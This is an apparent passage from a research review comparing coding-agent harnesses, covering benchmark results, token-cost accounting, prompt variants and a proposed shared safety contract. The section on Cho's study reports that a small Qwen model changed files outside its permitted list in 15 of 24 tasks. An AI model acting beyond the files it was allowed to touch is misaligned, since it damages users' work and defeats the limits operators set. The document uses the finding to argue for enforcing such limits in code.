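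A token count can mean different things in different APIs. Arjmandi (2026) initially miscalculated costs when comparing harnesses in *Harness or Model?*. Some software kits include tokens read from the cache in their input token counts, and others don't. The program that combined the counts applied one convention to all of them and overstated the cost of one harness by a factor of roughly five to eight. The study's spending limit used the same figures, so the error made the limit too strict. The reverse error would let an agent spend more than its operator had allowed.

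Perfect translation is therefore unrealistic, but it isn't needed to meet the safety requirement. The requirement allows a refusal when an adapter cannot express something, as long as the adapter detects and reports the loss.

### Performance behind a shared harness

The third premise, that adapters don't reduce performance, has some support. Gupta and colleagues compared their own scores with 66 published ones. In 44 cases the published score fell within their margin of error, in 17 their harness did better, and in five it did worse.

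One limitation of these results is that the public version of SWE-Bench-Pro, one of the four benchmarks, contains later versions of the code, where an agent can find the answer. Qwen3-Coder Next scored 57.75% on this version, compared with a published 44.3%, but 43.39% after the researchers removed the later code. Providers' scores may have the same flaw, so it is unclear how many of the 17 improvements are real.

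The second limitation is that the harness varied between models. Gupta and colleagues supply 80 configurations, each of which sets the prompt, tools and reasoning settings for one model on one benchmark. Their results support a shared core with adjustments for each model family, but do not show that a completely uniform harness would do as well.

Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested a uniform approach in 432 runs, with six models, 24 small tasks and three versions of the instructions. "Harness" here means only the prompt. The light version had two lines. The balanced version added a four-step process and a list of files the model could use. The strict version had six stages, explicit success criteria and the same kind of file list. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

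| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with extended thinking | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 0.0% | 58.3% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 16.7% | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4, 2 billion parameters | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

No version was best for every model. But Cho ran each combination only once, so the margins of error are wide, with a 95% interval of 36.6% to 78.2% for a score of 58.3%. The drop for Gemini and the peak for the small Qwen model are probably real, but the differences for the large Qwen model could be due to chance. Current models may also be less sensitive to the version than these older ones.

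All 18 of Gemini's failures under the two longer prompts were replies in the wrong format. Cho suggests that the longer instructions led it to explain its work instead of returning only the required JSON. A parser that extracted the JSON might have accepted some of those answers, so the parser may account for part of the prompt's apparent effect.

### The case for designing model and harness together

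Some companies train a model and build its harness together, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex. Codex was built for a competitor's models, so the gap doesn't show how Claude Code compares with a neutral harness. GLM-5.1 scored almost the same in all four harnesses tested.

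In a more relevant comparison, Arjmandi ran the same 80 programming tasks in each vendor's own harness and in a neutral one called deepagents. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference was statistically clear, and the study was too small to rule out a gap of several percentage points.

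With Opus, Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on tasks from real code repositories and almost 24 points better on programming contest problems, a difference the averages don't show. Arjmandi noticed this difference only after seeing the data, and there were just 19 contest problems, so the difference needs a separate test.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) puts a figure on the cost of a shared harness. Choosing the best harness for each model raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points over using a single one for all. It measures how well a particular model suits a particular harness with this formula:

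```
I(m,h) = Q(m,h) − Q(m) − Q(h) + Q
```

Q(m,h) is the average score of model m in harness h, Q(m) is the model's average over all harnesses, Q(h) is the harness's average over all models, and Q is the overall average. A positive result means the pair does better than expected from the two separate averages. If designing a model and harness together helps only that pair, the result should be positive.

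Other results suggest that the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which five harnesses with the same model differed by 4.9 points, while twelve models in the same harness differed by 16.8. Some harness improvements also transfer between models. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed a harness so that it shortened old tool results and responded when the agent got stuck. With a very small context window, the number of problems solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same change helped three other models without further tuning.

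Later training can also fit a model to a harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a system called Polar, which trains models inside existing harnesses without altering the harnesses. One model gained only 0.6 points in its own vendor's Qwen Code but 22.6 points in Codex, presumably because it had less left to learn in a harness it was already familiar with. If so, a model's advantage in its vendor's own harness is partly familiarity, which it can gain in other harnesses through training.

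### Tests for a model that can change

A clean test run has limits, and the test must also reach the same model the agent will use, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

Arjmandi's system checked the model's identity before every stage of the study by comparing the name the server reported with the one he had chosen, and by prompting the model for its training cutoff date. DeepSeek's model gave three different dates on different occasions, so he stopped relying on the answers. On another occasion, the check queried whichever host the gateway OpenRouter chose by default, although the study used a DeepSeek model on one particular host. A contract test with the same fault could approve one host while the agent used another.

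Guo and colleagues describe developers updating both the model and the harness using records of earlier runs. A test result then becomes outdated whenever either one changes.

For these reasons, the contract should rely on the harness's own checks where possible, and on tests only for what the harness can't observe.

### Shared safety rules and separate tools

The evidence counts against using the same harness for every model, but not against using the same safety contract. The adjustments that improved performance were mostly to prompts and the form of the tools. The contract specifies which actions the harness will carry out, and those rules can stay fixed while the tools vary.

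| Same for every model | Free to vary |
|---|---|
| The harness refuses an ambiguous edit | The model edits by replacing text or by writing a patch |
| Only a keystroke or click approves an action | The prompt tells the model how thoroughly to check its work |
| The harness marks a shortened result as shortened | The harness chooses how much of the result to show |
| The harness limits which files a tool can change | The tools for reading and editing are combined or separate |

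The two columns can affect each other. Suppose a harness has no shell and lets the model edit files only by replacing text, so the model cannot delete files. The developer then switches to a GPT model and, following Amazon's advice, provides apply_patch. A patch can include an instruction to delete a file, so the new tool gives the model an ability the old one did not. To keep the safety contract, the harness must block deletions in patches or ask the user to approve them.

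Cho's results show why these limits belong in code and not in the prompt. The programme running the tests applied whatever file changes the model wrote. Under the strict prompt, which listed the permitted files, the small Qwen model still changed files outside the list in 15 of 24 tasks, while Gemini never did. Replacing Gemini with Qwen would have led to more unauthorised changes under the same instructions. Checking each file's path before writing to it would have blocked those changes whichever model was used.

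A vendor may also make its product safer by designing both the model and the harness. A model trained on the exact tools it will use should write fewer malformed calls, and the vendor can correct faults on both sides. But such a vendor could still follow the same eight clauses, and doing so would protect its users when it releases the next model. There is also no direct evidence on whether these integrated products are safer, because Arjmandi turned off the vendors' own approval and sandbox features to run all the harnesses under the same conditions, and the other benchmarks here mainly measure completed tasks.

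Zhu and colleagues draw a similar boundary in their paper on a unified evaluation framework. They want a standard harness for comparing models, but would leave companies free to change the harnesses in their products. A safety contract would have to cover those products too, because they act on users' files.

### Who would bear the cost

Without a shared format, every harness needs an adapter for every model family. Ten harnesses and seven families would need 70 adapters. If all of them used one format, each would need a single adapter, or 17 in total. The saving would be smaller in practice, because harness developers would still adjust prompts and tools for each family.

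Model developers are best placed to supply the adapter for a model family because they know the training format. They could publish a tested template and parser with each release, and train the model in several harnesses. But a company that sells its own harness may have little commercial reason to make its model work equally well in a rival's.

Hosts would have to report truncation correctly, name the exact model they serve and repeat the tests after an update. They would also have to apply the contract's clauses to actions they carry out themselves. Open Responses distinguishes tools that run in the developer's application from those that run on the provider's servers (InfoQ, 2026). With the second kind, the harness may receive the result only after the action has happened, when its own checks are too late to prevent it.

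Most of the remaining work would fall to harness authors, who have the least control over its timing. MCP now guarantees at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, but a model's behavior can change on the day of its release.

Some of these requirements would increase token use, because each refused call means another attempt. A neutral harness may already be more expensive than a model provider's own. In Arjmandi's corrected figures, with Opus 4.8, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness. With GPT-5.5, it cost 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. The Opus result is uncertain because some records are missing.

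Strictness can also make a harness look worse than its competitors. A tolerant parser may repair a malformed call and solve the task, while a strict one records a failure. Benchmarks that count only solved tasks therefore favour harnesses that guess what a malformed call meant. Recording unauthorised changes alongside solved tasks would let buyers see the harm these guesses cause.
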